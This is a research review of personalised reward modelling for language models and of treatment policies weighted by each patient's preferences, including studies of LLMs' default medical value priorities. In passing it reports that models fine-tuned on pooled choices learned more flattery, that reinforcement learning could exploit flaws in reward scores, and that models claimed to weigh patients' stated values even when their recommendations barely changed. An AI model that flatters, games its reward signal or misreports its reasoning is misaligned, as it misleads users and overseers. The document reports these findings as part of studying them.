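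No table could have a column for everything a language model might write. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, therefore replace the columns with a function φ, which calculates a short list of feature scores from the text of any prompt x and answer y. The score for user i is

r_i(x, y) = w_i · φ(x, y) = w_i1 × φ_1(x, y) + … + w_iB × φ_B(x, y)

where B is the number of shared features. The Bradley-Terry formula then turns the gap between two of these scores into the probability that the user prefers one answer to the other.

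Training fits the features and all the users' weights together. Everyone's comparisons shape the features, but each user's weights depend only on their own comparisons. Bose and colleagues first average the prediction error within each user, so someone who made 200 comparisons has no more influence on the features than someone who made ten. In the simplest version, engineers replace only the last layer of an existing reward model, so that it outputs several scores instead of one. For a new user, they keep the features fixed and fit only the weights.

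LoRe requires each person's weights to be zero or more and to add up to one. This stops one user's weights from being many times larger than another's, but it also rules out negative weights. If some users dislike long answers, training has to produce a separate feature that rewards brevity.

### A new user's first three comparisons

The earlier example with two answers shows how the weights move. Answer A scores 80 for thoroughness and 30 for brevity, and answer B scores 50 and 70. A third answer, C, scores 70 and 55, like the third drug. Here the scores are divided by ten, which sets how noisy the choices are. The new user's weight on thoroughness, w, starts at 0.5, and brevity gets the remaining 1 − w. After each choice, the engineer updates the weight by the rule

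new w = w + 0.02 × (1 − p) × s

In this rule, p is the probability the model gave to the user's choice, and s is how fast the chosen answer's lead grows as w rises. The engineer picks the step size, 0.02.

| User's choice | Lead of the chosen answer | Predicted probability | New w |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 7w − 4 | 0.38 | 0.587 |
| C over A | 2.5 − 3.5w | 0.61 | 0.560 |
| C over B | 3.5w − 1.5 | 0.61 | 0.587 |

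The first choice moves the weight most because the model gave it a low probability and A and B differ more than the other pairs. Someone whose true weight is 0.65 would be more likely than not to make each of these choices. The estimate ends at 0.587, just above the 0.57 at which A and B tie. Searching instead for the weight that best explains all three choices gives about 0.79.

The two estimates differ so much because three comparisons contain little information. For a true weight of 0.65, the standard error (the typical size of the estimation error) is about 0.24. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 35 comparisons as informative as the one between A and B, even though this user has only one free weight. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the starting point. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses meta-learning, which trains the starting point so that a few updates produce a good model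 for each user.

Some comparisons reveal more about w than others. A comparison provides roughly p(1 − p)s² of information about w, which at a weight of 0.65 is 11.4 for A against B, 3.0 for A against C and 2.6 for B against C. Asking about A and B therefore provides about as much information as asking four of either other question. Comparisons with a predictable answer provide little, because p(1 − p) is close to zero. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) presents PReF, a method that combines shared features with active questions, which are comparisons chosen for how much the answer should reveal about a new user's weights. Good questions cannot make up for a missing feature. If this user cares mainly about a friendly tone, comparisons scored only on thoroughness and brevity will not show it.

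### Other ways to represent a user

Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and co-authors published in 2024, replaces the weights with a code, a list of numbers that a neural network infers from all of a user's comparisons. The reward model takes the code as an input alongside the answer. A new user needs no fitting, because the network produces the code in one pass. The code can also change the scores in more complicated ways than a weighted sum can. During training, the method adds random noise to the codes so that nearby codes tend to give sensible scores even if no training user had them. Bose and colleagues object that methods of this kind need a lot of data from each user and generalise poorly to new users, although they are presenting a competing method.

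PAL, also from 2024, gives each user an ideal point and scores an answer higher the closer it lies to that point. This suits preferences for a particular amount of something, such as length. Someone who wants about 200 words will dislike both 100 and 500, whereas a weight on length alone would always score either the shortest or the longest answer highest. To reduce the data needed, PAL describes each user's ideal point as a mixture of a few shared prototypes, so each user again needs only a short list of weights. In a second version, the ideal point depends on the prompt, and Bose and colleagues show that this version is a special case of their formula. Ideal points and weights also differ less than they seem to, because a learned feature could measure closeness to 200 words.

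A single set of weights may not suit every question a user asks. In *EpiPersona*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) try to separate a user's lasting traits from the circumstances of each conversation. Their model matches each past choice to the nearest entry in a shared list of traits, then combines the user's traits with the current question to score the answers. They report the largest improvements over earlier methods when the test conversations differ from those in the training data.

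A language model can also adapt to a user in context, without retraining. The developer puts the user's past comparisons into the model's input and asks it to predict the next one. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, prove that a simplified model of this kind can remain wrong about some users, however many comparisons it receives. The model estimates a user's weights by averaging their past choices and applying a fixed multiplier, but the average levels off as preferences get stronger. For a single feature that differs by 1 in every pair, the average is 0.46 when the user's weight is 1 and 0.91 when it is 3. With a multiplier that is right for a weight of 1, the model estimates a weight of 3 as about 2. A user with weights of 3 and 1 on two features prefers a gain of 1 on the first to a gain of 2.5 on the second, but the model would predict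 the opposite.

The paper's conclusion that binary choices are not enough, which it follows with a proposal to add response times, is too broad. Ordinary logistic regression would recover both weights from enough choices of the same kind, so the problem is the paper's simplified model, which has a single layer and a restricted form. The proof does not cover the much deeper models that developers use.

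Learned features also have no names. Engineers can often mix the features together and adjust the weights to match without changing any prediction, so a weight of 0.4 on the third feature may mean nothing to the user. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) train a reward model made of several small scoring functions, called experts, and a router that weights the experts for each prompt. With ordinary training, the experts ended up behaving almost alike, so the researchers added penalties that encourage the router to use few experts per prompt but all of them overall, and that discourage the experts' scores from moving together.

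They tested this on questions and answers from the SHP dataset, without giving the model the subject of each question. Each expert specialised in a subject. On average, 85 per cent of the prompts that activated an expert most strongly belonged to its main subject, compared with 61 per cent without the penalties. For example, the router gave the cooking expert 88 per cent of the weight on a question about crushing garlic. Overall accuracy fell from 72.9 to 70.2 per cent.

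The researchers personalised the model by retraining only the router. With 50 examples, accuracy on another dataset rose by 25.8 points, against 9.6 points for the same design without the penalties. Each gain is measured from that model's own starting point, so the gains alone don't show which model ended up more accurate. Users also can't tell from an expert's label which preferences the model has recorded for them. The label "cooking", for example, indicates only that the expert is good at judging answers about cooking.

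### Which differences among training users matter

Shared features can only capture differences that showed up in the training users' choices. Suppose answers vary in thoroughness and warmth, and every training user cares twice as much about thoroughness as about warmth. Some have weights of 2 and 1, and others, who choose more consistently, have 4 and 2. All of them would value an answer that scores 1 for thoroughness and 2 for warmth the same as one that scores 2 and 0. Training therefore does not push the model to distinguish these answers, although a new user who cares only about warmth would strongly prefer the first. Adding training users would help only if some of them had a different ratio.

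Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, makes this idea precise. Let λ_i be the true weights of user i, and let g be an error in the features that the model has learned for some answer. The error changes that user's score by λ_i · g, so its average visible effect is

average over users of (λ_i · g)²

If this average is zero, the error affects nobody's choices and cannot be detected from the data. In the example, g = (1, −2) is such an error, because 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0 and 4 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = 0. If users' weights vary enough to cover every direction, every error affects at least one user's choices. With five independent features, this requires at least five users whose weights are not linear combinations of one another's.

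Kang proves that a weaker condition is enough. The users' weights have to cover only those directions in which an error could change which answer is best for somebody. If warmth never affects which answer is best, the model can get warmth wrong without harm. When the condition holds, a simple method that keeps refitting the model and favouring high-scoring answers has a bounded total loss of reward, however long it runs. When it fails, the total loss grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions, for any method in a broad class. This growth can be slow, so a system without enough diversity among its users may still be useful, but it will never entirely stop making mistakes that lose reward.

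The theorems cover a fixed set of users who keep coming back, and they require each user's best answer to beat the runner-up by some minimum margin. They apply only indirectly to someone who arrives after training. If the training users were varied enough to get the features right, only the newcomer's own weights remain to be learned. Apart from the proofs, Kang's evidence comes from simulations. In the main simulation, ten artificial users with ten hidden features made choices over 400,000 rounds, and the losses nearly stopped well before the halfway point. Those users met the diversity condition, so the simulation did not test what happens when it fails.

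Recruiting people from many countries and age groups makes varied preferences more likely but does not guarantee them, because people from very different backgrounds can give thoroughness and warmth the same relative weight. Developers also cannot fully check for this variety by inspecting the fitted weights, because the model will lack any feature that no training user's choices revealed.

### What happened when real users returned

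PRISM asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to write their own prompts and rate up to four answers from a pool of 21 language models. It recorded 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings, or about 5 conversations and 46 ratings per person. Participants also described how they wanted AI systems to behave. *PEARL* (2026) calls it the only public dataset that combines lasting user identities, preference profiles, numerical ratings and several candidate answers per prompt. Much of the research on personalisation therefore depends on the same 1,500 people, though studies use different subsets of the data. *One Adapts to Any* keeps 1,287 users with an average of six conversations each, while *PEARL* drops near-ties and incomplete sets of answers, leaving 18.5 per cent of the interactions.

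PRISM's models date from 2023 and were told to keep answers under 50 words. This controlled for length, but it also left users little choice between long and short answers, which was a leading source of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. PRISM may therefore understate how much users could gain from personalisation.

For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited the PRISM participants back two years later, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each person talked with four models without knowing which was which: an ordinary model, a model given a description of the user in its prompt, a model fine-tuned on everyone's PRISM choices, and a model fine-tuned to adapt to each person's choices. Participants discussed a subject of their choice, something important to them, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing. They picked the best opening answer, continued each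 conversation, and then ranked and rated the models.

People preferred both fine-tuned models to the other two, but the model adapted to each individual did only slightly better than the one trained on pooled choices. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning what this population liked in general, including more flattery. A model trained on pooled choices can also adapt to individuals indirectly, because people who ask similar questions may want similar answers.

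This is the strongest evidence so far on real users, but it does not rule out that individual models could do much better. The personal data were sparse and two years old, and the researchers used an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024. They also trained the language model directly on the choices, without a separate reward model, so the experiment did not test LoRe, VPL or PAL. Other evidence is mixed too. Kang cites 2025 work by Rezk and co-authors in which models without personalisation often matched or beat personalised ones, both at predicting choices and in the quality of final answers.

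Kirk's team repeated the experiment with simulated users, using GPT-4o to play each participant. The simulation ranked the four models in roughly the same order as people did, but it was much worse at predicting an individual's choices and fell far short of how consistent people were with themselves. The simulated users also resembled one another more than real people do, and chose different topics. Simulation may therefore be good enough to compare two models on average, but it is weakest at predicting individual choices, which a test of personalisation depends on. Most published methods have nevertheless relied on simulated users.

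### A benchmark built from personal criteria

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can tell which of two good answers suits a particular user. The benchmark has 2,830 questions, each from a different user, on arts and entertainment, lifestyle, and society and culture. It draws on an earlier dataset that lists the points each user wanted an answer to cover. For each question, the language model Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that covered these points and one that deliberately avoided them. A reward model is correct if it scores the first answer higher. The users themselves never chose between the two answers, so the labels reflect whether an answer covers the listed points.

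The best result was 76 per cent, also from Gemini-3-Flash. But the reward models in the main test received no information about the user, so that figure measures how well general quality predicts personal fit. The same model was almost always right when given the user's history and actual criteria. The researchers also trained smaller models on data from another source and tested them with and without a persona, a short summary of the user's interests.

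| Reward model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash, no user information | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash, given history and criteria | 97.8% | 99.1% | 98.6% |
| Bradley-Terry (3B), no persona | 69.0% | 71.2% | 71.0% |
| Bradley-Terry (3B), with persona | 68.0% | 68.6% | 69.1% |
| VPL (8B), no persona | 58.3% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| VPL (8B), with persona | 62.7% | 70.5% | 66.7% |
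| PAL (8B), no persona | 48.8% | 49.3% | 51.5% |
| PAL (8B), with persona | 52.0% | 56.7% | 57.3% |

The sizes in brackets are the billions of parameters in the underlying language model. The small Bradley-Terry model without a persona beat every personalised method in all three subjects, and adding the persona made it slightly worse. The results are not a fair test of VPL and PAL, because both normally learn from several comparisons by the same person and the benchmark has only one question per user. For example, the researchers had to replace PAL's personal weights with a network that estimates them from the user's five most recent posts.

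Adding raw user histories to the input of general reward models also lowered their accuracy. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded the original level, when a separate model first turned the history into a list of the user's likely criteria. Working out what a user wants from the answer to a given question thus seems harder than judging the answer against known criteria.

Ma's team presents the two answers in each pair as equally good in general, but in the team's own data, people rated the helpfulness of the preferred answers at 4.89 to 4.97 on a five-point scale and that of the rejected ones at 4.30 to 4.55. A simple program that used only the frequency of common words such as "the" and "of" picked the preferred answer up to 65 per cent of the time. Part of the score above 50 per cent may therefore reflect quality or style rather than personal fit.

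### From a personal score to an answer

An individual reward model doesn't affect the answers a user sees until a developer connects it to the language model. In the simplest method, best-of-N selection, the language model writes several answers, the reward model scores them with the user's weights, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. This requires no training of the language model, but with 16 answers, the language model has to write 16 times as much text. Because the reward model's features are shared across users, the system can calculate them once for each answer, then rank the same 16 answers for a different person with a few multiplications. Best-of-N selection can choose only among the answers written, so if 1 per cent of a model's answers have the style a user wants, a batch of 16 will contain one only 15 per cent of the time.

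Guided decoding applies the score while the language model generates text, making words that lead to a higher reward more likely. It can produce answers that the model would rarely give on its own. But checking ten possible continuations at each of 300 steps takes 3,000 evaluations, and a reward model trained on complete answers may be unreliable on unfinished ones. A method that needs less computation trains one language model for each shared feature and combines them using the user's weights. As Bose and colleagues explain, this avoids training a separate model for every user.

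Fine-tuning a separate model for each user shifts most of the computation to training, but the system must store every copy. A full copy of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so copies for a million users would take 16 million gigabytes. In PRISM-X's individual model, all users instead share one fine-tuned model, and the system puts ten learned vectors in front of each prompt to represent the user. These vectors are mixtures of shared vectors, so the system stores only the mixing weights for each person. Describing the user in the prompt needs no training, and the user can read and correct the description. But in PRISM-X this approach used 38 times as many tokens (pieces of text) when answering, and people liked the results less.

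Ma and colleagues compared best-of-16 selection with reinforcement learning, using a very small language model. Another model scored how well the answers met users' criteria, and the average score without a reward model was 0.14. The best of six reward models raised it to 0.23 with best-of-16 selection and to 0.33 with reinforcement learning, while the worst lowered it to 0.08 with reinforcement learning. The team had switched off the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, so training could exploit flaws in the reward models' scores.

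The same experiment shows why developers should test the final answers as well as the reward model. The reward model with the lowest benchmark accuracy led to the second-best answers under both methods. Across the six models, the rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and answer quality was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, where 1 would be perfect agreement. These correlations were higher than those for two older benchmarks, but six models are too few to establish much.

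### Too little data and newcomers

Shared features reduce the number of judgments a person has to make, but the three-comparison example shows that they do not remove the problem. One response is to have an AI system guess most of a user's choices and to collect the limited number of human answers where the guesses are worst. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) estimate how much each human answer would improve the data and give extra priority to people whom the data represent badly. They score the quality of each person's data as 1 minus the average squared error of the guesses. In one of their main settings, a person with a score of 0.7 gets about 2.5 times the priority of someone with a score of 0.9, if an answer from either would reduce the error equally.

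With human answers for 20 per cent of comparisons, the method closed 75 to 86 per cent of the average gap in predictive quality between training only on AI guesses and training only on correct labels. But the "people" in this test were written profiles with synthetic preferences. The result may not hold for real people, because AI guesses about real individuals were poor in PRISM-X.

A new user with no history can start with the general model. The individual model in PRISM-X learns a generic user alongside the real ones and uses it for anyone without a history. New users then get roughly what pooled training would have given them, and the answers they receive become more personal as they make choices. How quickly this happens depends on the method. *PRISP* (2026) tested adaptation with 1 to 50 examples per user and found that competing methods improved little or not at all as the number of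 examples grew.

### Stereotypes and privacy

Developers could fill the gap with demographic information, for example by assuming that an older user wants formal answers. Bose and colleagues object that predefined groups hide differences among their members. In PRISM-X, some participants used a model that was given only demographic facts about them, such as age and employment, while others used one that was also given a summary of their past preferences. The differences between these versions were minimal, so the experiment offers little support for either kind of description. Participants also viewed systems that asked for their preferences more favourably than systems that inferred them from demographics, chat history or psychological profiles.

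Fitting weights to a user's choices does not require demographic categories, but it can stereotype users in another way. After two or three comparisons, a method built on prototypes may place a user near a common type and score answers accordingly. A developer can reduce this risk by starting everyone from the same average, offering a wider range of answers when the weights are uncertain, and letting users correct the result. Demographic information could still serve as a weak starting guess that a few choices override, but answers for a user who makes no choices would keep being scored by that guess.

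Privacy is harder to protect when a system needs past conversations to learn someone's tastes. Shared features help because a phone or computer could fit its user's few weights without sending the comparisons to the developer. *PRISP* similarly adapts to a new user with only that user's data. However, training the shared features still requires people to provide comparisons. The weights can also be sensitive. If one feature separates answers that favour a political party from answers that oppose it, the user's weight for that feature reveals their politics even after the system has deleted every conversation.

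## Treatment recommendations that use each patient's own weights

A treatment policy is a rule that recommends a treatment based on a patient's characteristics. Statisticians usually learn one from trial data or medical records by looking for the rule with the best average outcome, so they must first pick a single outcome. If they pick symptom relief, the rule ignores side effects. They can instead use a weighted sum of benefit and harm as the reward and let the weights differ between patients, as in an individual reward model. Because the outcomes have names, a patient can understand and correct a weight of 0.65 on symptom relief, which is rarely possible for weights on a language model's learned features.

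### One analysis for every possible weight

Let Q_relief(x, a) be the average symptom relief for patients with characteristics x who take treatment a, and let Q_safety(x, a) be their average freedom from side-effects. Researchers can estimate both with regressions. For a patient who puts weight w on relief, the expected reward is

Q_w(x, a) = w × Q_relief(x, a) + (1 − w) × Q_safety(x, a)

and the policy recommends the treatment with the highest Q_w. The two regressions do not depend on w, so researchers fit them once and can then find the best treatment for any weight by arithmetic. With drugs A and B and the third drug from earlier, drug B is best for weights below 0.43, the third drug for weights from 0.43 to 0.71, and drug A above that.

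The regressions need either a randomised trial or records of everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome. Otherwise, a drug that doctors reserve for the sickest patients will look harmful. Every kind of patient must also have had some chance of receiving each treatment.

This approach goes back to Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy, whose 2012 work on schizophrenia treatment balanced symptom relief against weight gain. Luckett, Laber and colleagues (2021) call it inverse preference elicitation in *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes*. A doctor can show the patient which preference weights would make each treatment the best choice, instead of measuring the patient's own weights first and then looking up the treatment.

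The calculation is harder when treatment involves several decisions, because the value of the first drug depends on what the patient would choose next. Suppose half the patients who start on drug A respond well and score 90 for relief and 30 for freedom from side effects. The rest can raise the dose, which gives scores of 70 and 10, or switch to drug B, which gives 50 and 60. Patients who start on drug B always score 50 and 70.

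The researcher starts with the last decision. Raising the dose is worth 10 + 60w and switching is worth 60 − 10w, so raising the dose is better above a weight of 0.71. Starting on drug A is therefore worth 45 + 25w for weights below 0.71 and 20 + 60w for weights above it. Starting on drug B is worth 70 − 20w, so it is better than starting on drug A for weights below 0.56.

| Weight on relief | First drug | If drug A fails |
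|---|---|---|
| Below 0.56 | B | – |
| 0.56 to 0.71 | A | Switch to B |
| Above 0.71 | A | Raise the dose |

These three plans cover every possible patient. A researcher who had fixed one weight at the start would have found only one of them.

Assuming a constant trade-off between relief and side-effects may be less restrictive than it seems. Luckett's team cites a proof by Butler and co-authors that, for a broad class of other ways to value two outcomes, the best policy also maximizes some weighted sum of the two.

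### Estimating the weight from a questionnaire

A patient who is unsure how much weight to give each treatment outcome can answer a questionnaire on topics such as how important certain activities are to them. Researchers treat the answers as signs of a hidden preference. Butler and co-authors developed this method in 2018 for yes-or-no questions and a single choice between two treatments. *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)* (Zhong and Wang, 2026) extends it to questions with more than two answers, more than two treatments, and several decisions in a row. The extended method also lets the preference change between decisions. In the paper's example, a student with epilepsy gives up driving to keep a clear head for college, then reverses that decision after moving to the suburbs.

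If h is a patient's hidden preference, the probability of answering yes to a question is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + bh)))

where a sets how common that answer is and b how strongly it depends on the preference. The weight on benefit is the standard normal probability below h, so a patient with h = 0.5 has a weight of 0.69 and a patient with h = −0.5 has a weight of 0.31. For one of the simulated questions, with a = 1.27 and b = 2.96, these patients would say yes 94 and 45 per cent of the time. For another, with a = 0.42 and b = 0.16, the figures are 62 and 58 per cent, so the answer reveals almost nothing. The method uses everyone's answers to estimate a and b for each question, and each patient's own answers to estimate h.

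The method then uses each patient's estimated weight to combine their recorded benefit and harm. From the results it builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no splits that ends in a recommendation. Zhong and Wang tested this only on simulated patients. The table shows how often the method picked the right treatment, or the right treatment at both stages when there were two decisions.

| Simulated problem | Method | 300 patients | 1,000 patients |
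|---|---|---|---|
| One decision, two treatments | APP-RL | 87% | 97% |
| One decision, two treatments | Butler and co-authors | 71% | 77% |
| One decision, three treatments | APP-RL | 85% | 97% |
| Two decisions, true rule is a tree | APP-RL | – | 92% |
| Two decisions, true rule is not a tree | APP-RL | – | 82% |

The comparison with the older method favours APP-RL, because the true rule was a tree and the older method used linear models.

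A bigger problem is that in the one-decision simulations, the best treatment depended only on patients' characteristics, and it was better by a fixed amount whatever the patient's weight. The tree also splits patients by their characteristics and not by their questionnaire answers, so two patients with the same characteristics and opposite preferences would get the same recommendation. The simulations therefore do not test whether the method can recommend different treatments to patients because their preferences differ. Letting the tree split on the estimated weight would be one way to allow this.

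### Inferring the weight from doctors' decisions

Most medical records contain no preference questionnaire, but they show what doctors prescribed. Luckett and colleagues assume that doctors try, sometimes unsuccessfully, to choose what is best by each patient's own standards. If so, the prescriptions are indirect evidence of the patients' weights. The method is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goal from their decisions.

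In the simplest version, all patients share one weight. The researcher tries many values between 0 and 1 and works out the best treatment for each patient at each value. The estimate is the value that makes the doctors' prescriptions most probable, allowing for mistakes. For example, if the prescriptions match the best treatment for 55 of 100 patients at a weight of 0.3 and for 75 at a weight of 0.6, the estimate is 0.6. But a weight that matched only 25 of the prescriptions would fit equally well if doctors were wrong three-quarters of the time. The paper excludes this case by assuming that doctors are more likely than not to choose the best treatment for every patient, and it proves that the weights can be recovered under that assumption.

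In a more flexible version, the weight depends on characteristics such as age. Patients with the same recorded characteristics still get the same weight, so this version captures differences between types of patient more than between individuals.

Luckett's team first tested the method on simulated patients. When the true weight on the first outcome was 0.25, a policy that considered only the more important second outcome had a value of 1.76.

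| Patients | Doctors choose correctly | Average estimated weight (standard deviation) | Value of learned policy | Best possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 0.34 (0.24) | 1.70 | 1.90 |
| 100 | 80% | 0.25 (0.05) | 1.89 | 1.90 |
| 500 | 60% | 0.25 (0.08) | 1.88 | 1.90 |
| 500 | 80% | 0.25 (0.01) | 1.90 | 1.90 |

With few patients and unreliable doctors, estimating the weight was slightly worse than ignoring the less important outcome. When the weights varied between simulated patients, the learned policy reached 1.71 with 500 patients, compared with 1.66 for maximising one outcome and 1.74 for the best possible policy.

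The team then used real records from the part of STEP-BD, a large study of bipolar disorder, in which doctors chose treatments freely. The decision was whether to prescribe an antidepressant, which may relieve depression but can trigger mania. The researchers estimated that a policy with weights that varied between patients would reduce the average depression score from 2.48 to 2.32 and the average mania score from 0.87 to 0.80 (lower is better). When the two scores were combined using the estimated weights, this was an 8.3 per cent improvement over standard care, compared with 1.8 per cent for the simplest policy, which used one weight for everyone.

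These percentages are hard to compare because the researchers scored each policy using the weights estimated for it. In a second analysis, of depression against side-effects, the simplest policy had better average scores on both outcomes than the policy with varying weights, but its reported improvement was smaller, at 5.2 against 6.1 per cent. The larger improvement could be real if the patients who care most about depression get the most relief from it, but errors in the estimated weights could also produce it. The shared weight on depression was itself unstable in this analysis, falling from 0.60 to 0.10 when the researchers let doctors' accuracy vary between patients.

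The results also fit poorly with the method's main assumption. In both analyses, doctors chose the best treatment for an estimated 43 to 49 per cent of patients, slightly worse than a coin toss. The method does not strictly require doctors to do better than that, but these estimates suggest that they did not usually succeed in following their patients' preferences.

Statistical tests strongly rejected the idea that all patients had the same weight. But differences in prescribing may come from doctors rather than patients. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found physicians' beliefs about appropriate treatment to be the strongest predictor of regional differences in US health spending, ahead of patients' preferences. A policy learned from prescriptions could therefore encode doctors' habits as patients' wishes. Asking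 even some of the patients directly would help show whether it does.

### Conflicting labels from patients and doctors

*Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* (Templin, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which patients and health providers chose between lipid-lowering drugs. Patients cared most about avoiding liver damage, followed by how they would take the drug and how often. Providers ranked the method and frequency of taking it lowest of the six features studied.

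Instead of pooling such judgments, PiPrO keeps two views of each case, one from the community and one from physicians, and combines them with a weight α:

combined score = α × community score + (1 − α) × physician score

The researchers tested it on 10,000 simulated cases. The model predicted an outcome, such as whether a patient would take their medication. Simulated community feedback covered every case but contained random errors. Simulated physician feedback covered only some cases and was skewed towards predictions that patients would take their medication. Reinforcement learning adjusted α to increase agreement with the feedback.

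The learned weight moved towards physicians when community feedback had more errors, and towards the community when physician feedback was more biased. It went close to 0 or 1 when only one source was poor, and stayed near 0.5 when both were. However, the weight that best predicted the true outcome was roughly between 0.4 and 0.6 in all four conditions the team examined, so the weights close to 0 or 1 made predictions worse.

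The simulation also has no conflict of preferences like the one over lipid-lowering drugs. Its two kinds of feedback are imperfect reports of the same true outcome, so when they disagree, at least one is wrong. By contrast, a patient's dislike of frequent doses is not an error that a better signal could correct. PiPrO also uses a single α for all cases, so it balances two groups and does not represent any individual patient's weights.

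### How much individualising is worth

Measuring each patient's weight takes time, so a health service needs to know how much it would gain. The value of individualising is

average of each patient's best option − average value of the best single option for everyone

Anirban Basu and David Meltzer called this quantity the expected value of individualised care in 2007. In the two-drug example, it is 63.9 − 60.6 = 3.3 points per patient.

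By this formula, individualising helps only when patients' weights differ enough that different drugs are best for different patients. If the weights in a population ranged from 0.6 to 1, everyone would be better off with drug A than with drug B, and individualising would gain nothing. The result also depends on comparing individual choice with the best single option. If a clinic currently gives everyone drug A because most patients prefer it, switching to individual choice would gain 10.4 points, but giving everyone drug B would gain 7.1 of those points without measuring individual patients' weights.

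The figure of 3.3 assumes that the clinic knows every patient's weight. Suppose it assigns a share e of patients in each group to the wrong drug. Each mistake costs 5.5 points in the larger group and 26 in the smaller one, so

net gain = 3.3 − e × (0.6 × 5.5 + 0.4 × 26) = 3.3 − 13.7e

The gain is 1.9 points if 10 per cent of patients get the wrong drug and 0.6 points if 20 per cent do. Above 24 per cent, giving everyone drug B is better. Staying below that rate is demanding, given that people changed their answers to controversial kidney allocation questions 10 to 18 per cent of the time. But these figures assume equal error rates across groups, which is pessimistic because most mistakes would probably occur in the group close to the threshold, where the wrong drug loses fewer points. If all of them did, individualising would never do worse than giving everyone drug B.

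### Default priorities in medical advice from language models

A language model that recommends a treatment gives some weight to benefits and harms even if nobody has told it what the patient wants. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) argues that human values enter at every stage of development, from the choice of training data to the ratings of answers. For example, about 40 contractors provided the human feedback for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model.

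Their main example is a 14-year-old boy who is fairly short for no clear medical reason. Two years of daily growth hormone injections could have rare adverse effects and might add little or no height. A doctor might decide against treatment, while the boy might think that even a chance of gaining 2 centimetres is worth it. When Yu's team asked GPT-4 to take the role of the doctor, the insurance company or the parents, its assessment of the case changed. This flexibility could help a patient, but would also let an insurer build its own priorities into a system that patients use.

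Yu and colleagues recommend learning from medical decision analysis, which estimates the probability of each outcome separately from how much a person values it. A doctor can then tell whether two recommendations differ because of the evidence or because of the weights. A single paragraph of advice from a language model usually mixes the two.

Chandak and colleagues measured the default priorities of 12 language models with ValuePrism, a test of 50 invented clinical dilemmas. Each dilemma has two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or discharging them. The researchers labelled whether each option promotes, violates or does not affect four values: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. They then used the Bradley-Terry formula, with each option's score built from the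 weights on these four values, to estimate the weights that best explained each model's choices.

The team asked each model about every case ten times, and 25 US physicians answered each case once. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70 per cent of the physicians chose the same option. But half of the models gave the same answer all ten times in at least three-quarters of the cases, and the models' consistency was almost unrelated to how much the physicians disagreed. In their written explanations, the models usually mentioned values on both sides before recommending the same option again.

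Consistency is useful in one respect, because a patient's treatment should not depend on chance. But when physicians are split 55 to 45, some patients will hear each recommendation, whereas patients who all use the same model will hear only one. The models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did, but this is little help to a patient whose clinic uses a single model.

Eight of the 12 models had priorities within the range that covered 95 per cent of the physicians. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro, gave autonomy between 6 and 13 per cent of the total weight, compared with 44 per cent for the physicians as a group.

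These percentages depend heavily on the labels. When other physicians relabelled the cases, the top value stayed the same for only 6 of the 12 models, and the full ranking for only 2. The finding that some models are further from the physicians than others depended less on the labels. The physicians were volunteers recruited mainly through academic medical centres, and the study did not ask patients. A model could match this panel closely and still give a particular patient's wishes the wrong weight.

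### What happens when the patient states a preference

A model's default matters less if it adapts when a patient says what they want. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Sanjay Basu (2026) tested whether four models adapt, using one cancer case and one heart case. He gave each model both cases with no stated preference and with each of 12 patient statements, such as a preference for quality of life over length of life, for a total of 104 trials. In each trial, the model made a recommendation and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5.

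| Model | Default aggressiveness | Average change | Changes in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 points | 6 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 points | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 points | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 points | 5 of 8 |

The last column covers the eight statements that should clearly make treatment more or less aggressive. Statements about risk and quality of life produced the largest changes. All four models reported taking the patient's values into account every time, so a doctor can't use that assurance to tell whether the recommendation changed.

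Basu describes the changes as modest. They averaged 13 to 27 per cent of the maximum possible, although the paper's text also gives 3 to 7 per cent, which does not match its data. It is hard to say how large the changes should have been. In the two-drug example, a patient whose weight on relief falls from 0.9 to 0.6 should still take drug A, but a fall from 0.6 to 0.5 should change the recommendation. A patient with chest discomfort may need the same first test whatever they prefer. The scale also limits some changes, since a model that starts at 2 can become only one point less aggressive.

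The models rated their own recommendations, and no doctor checked whether a recommendation rated 3 was more aggressive than one rated 2. The study used only two cases and one run per condition, so the differences between models could easily change in a larger study.

Basu also tried six ways of improving GPT-5.2's responses on the heart case. Asking it to score each treatment against several criteria, or to state its own default priorities first, raised the number of changes in the expected direction from 4 to 5 out of 8. Asking it to list the patient's values before answering slightly reduced how much its recommendations changed. None of the differences was statistically significant. For the sixth method, Basu requested an ethical review of the first recommendation but did not use it to revise that recommendation, so the review could not have changed the result.

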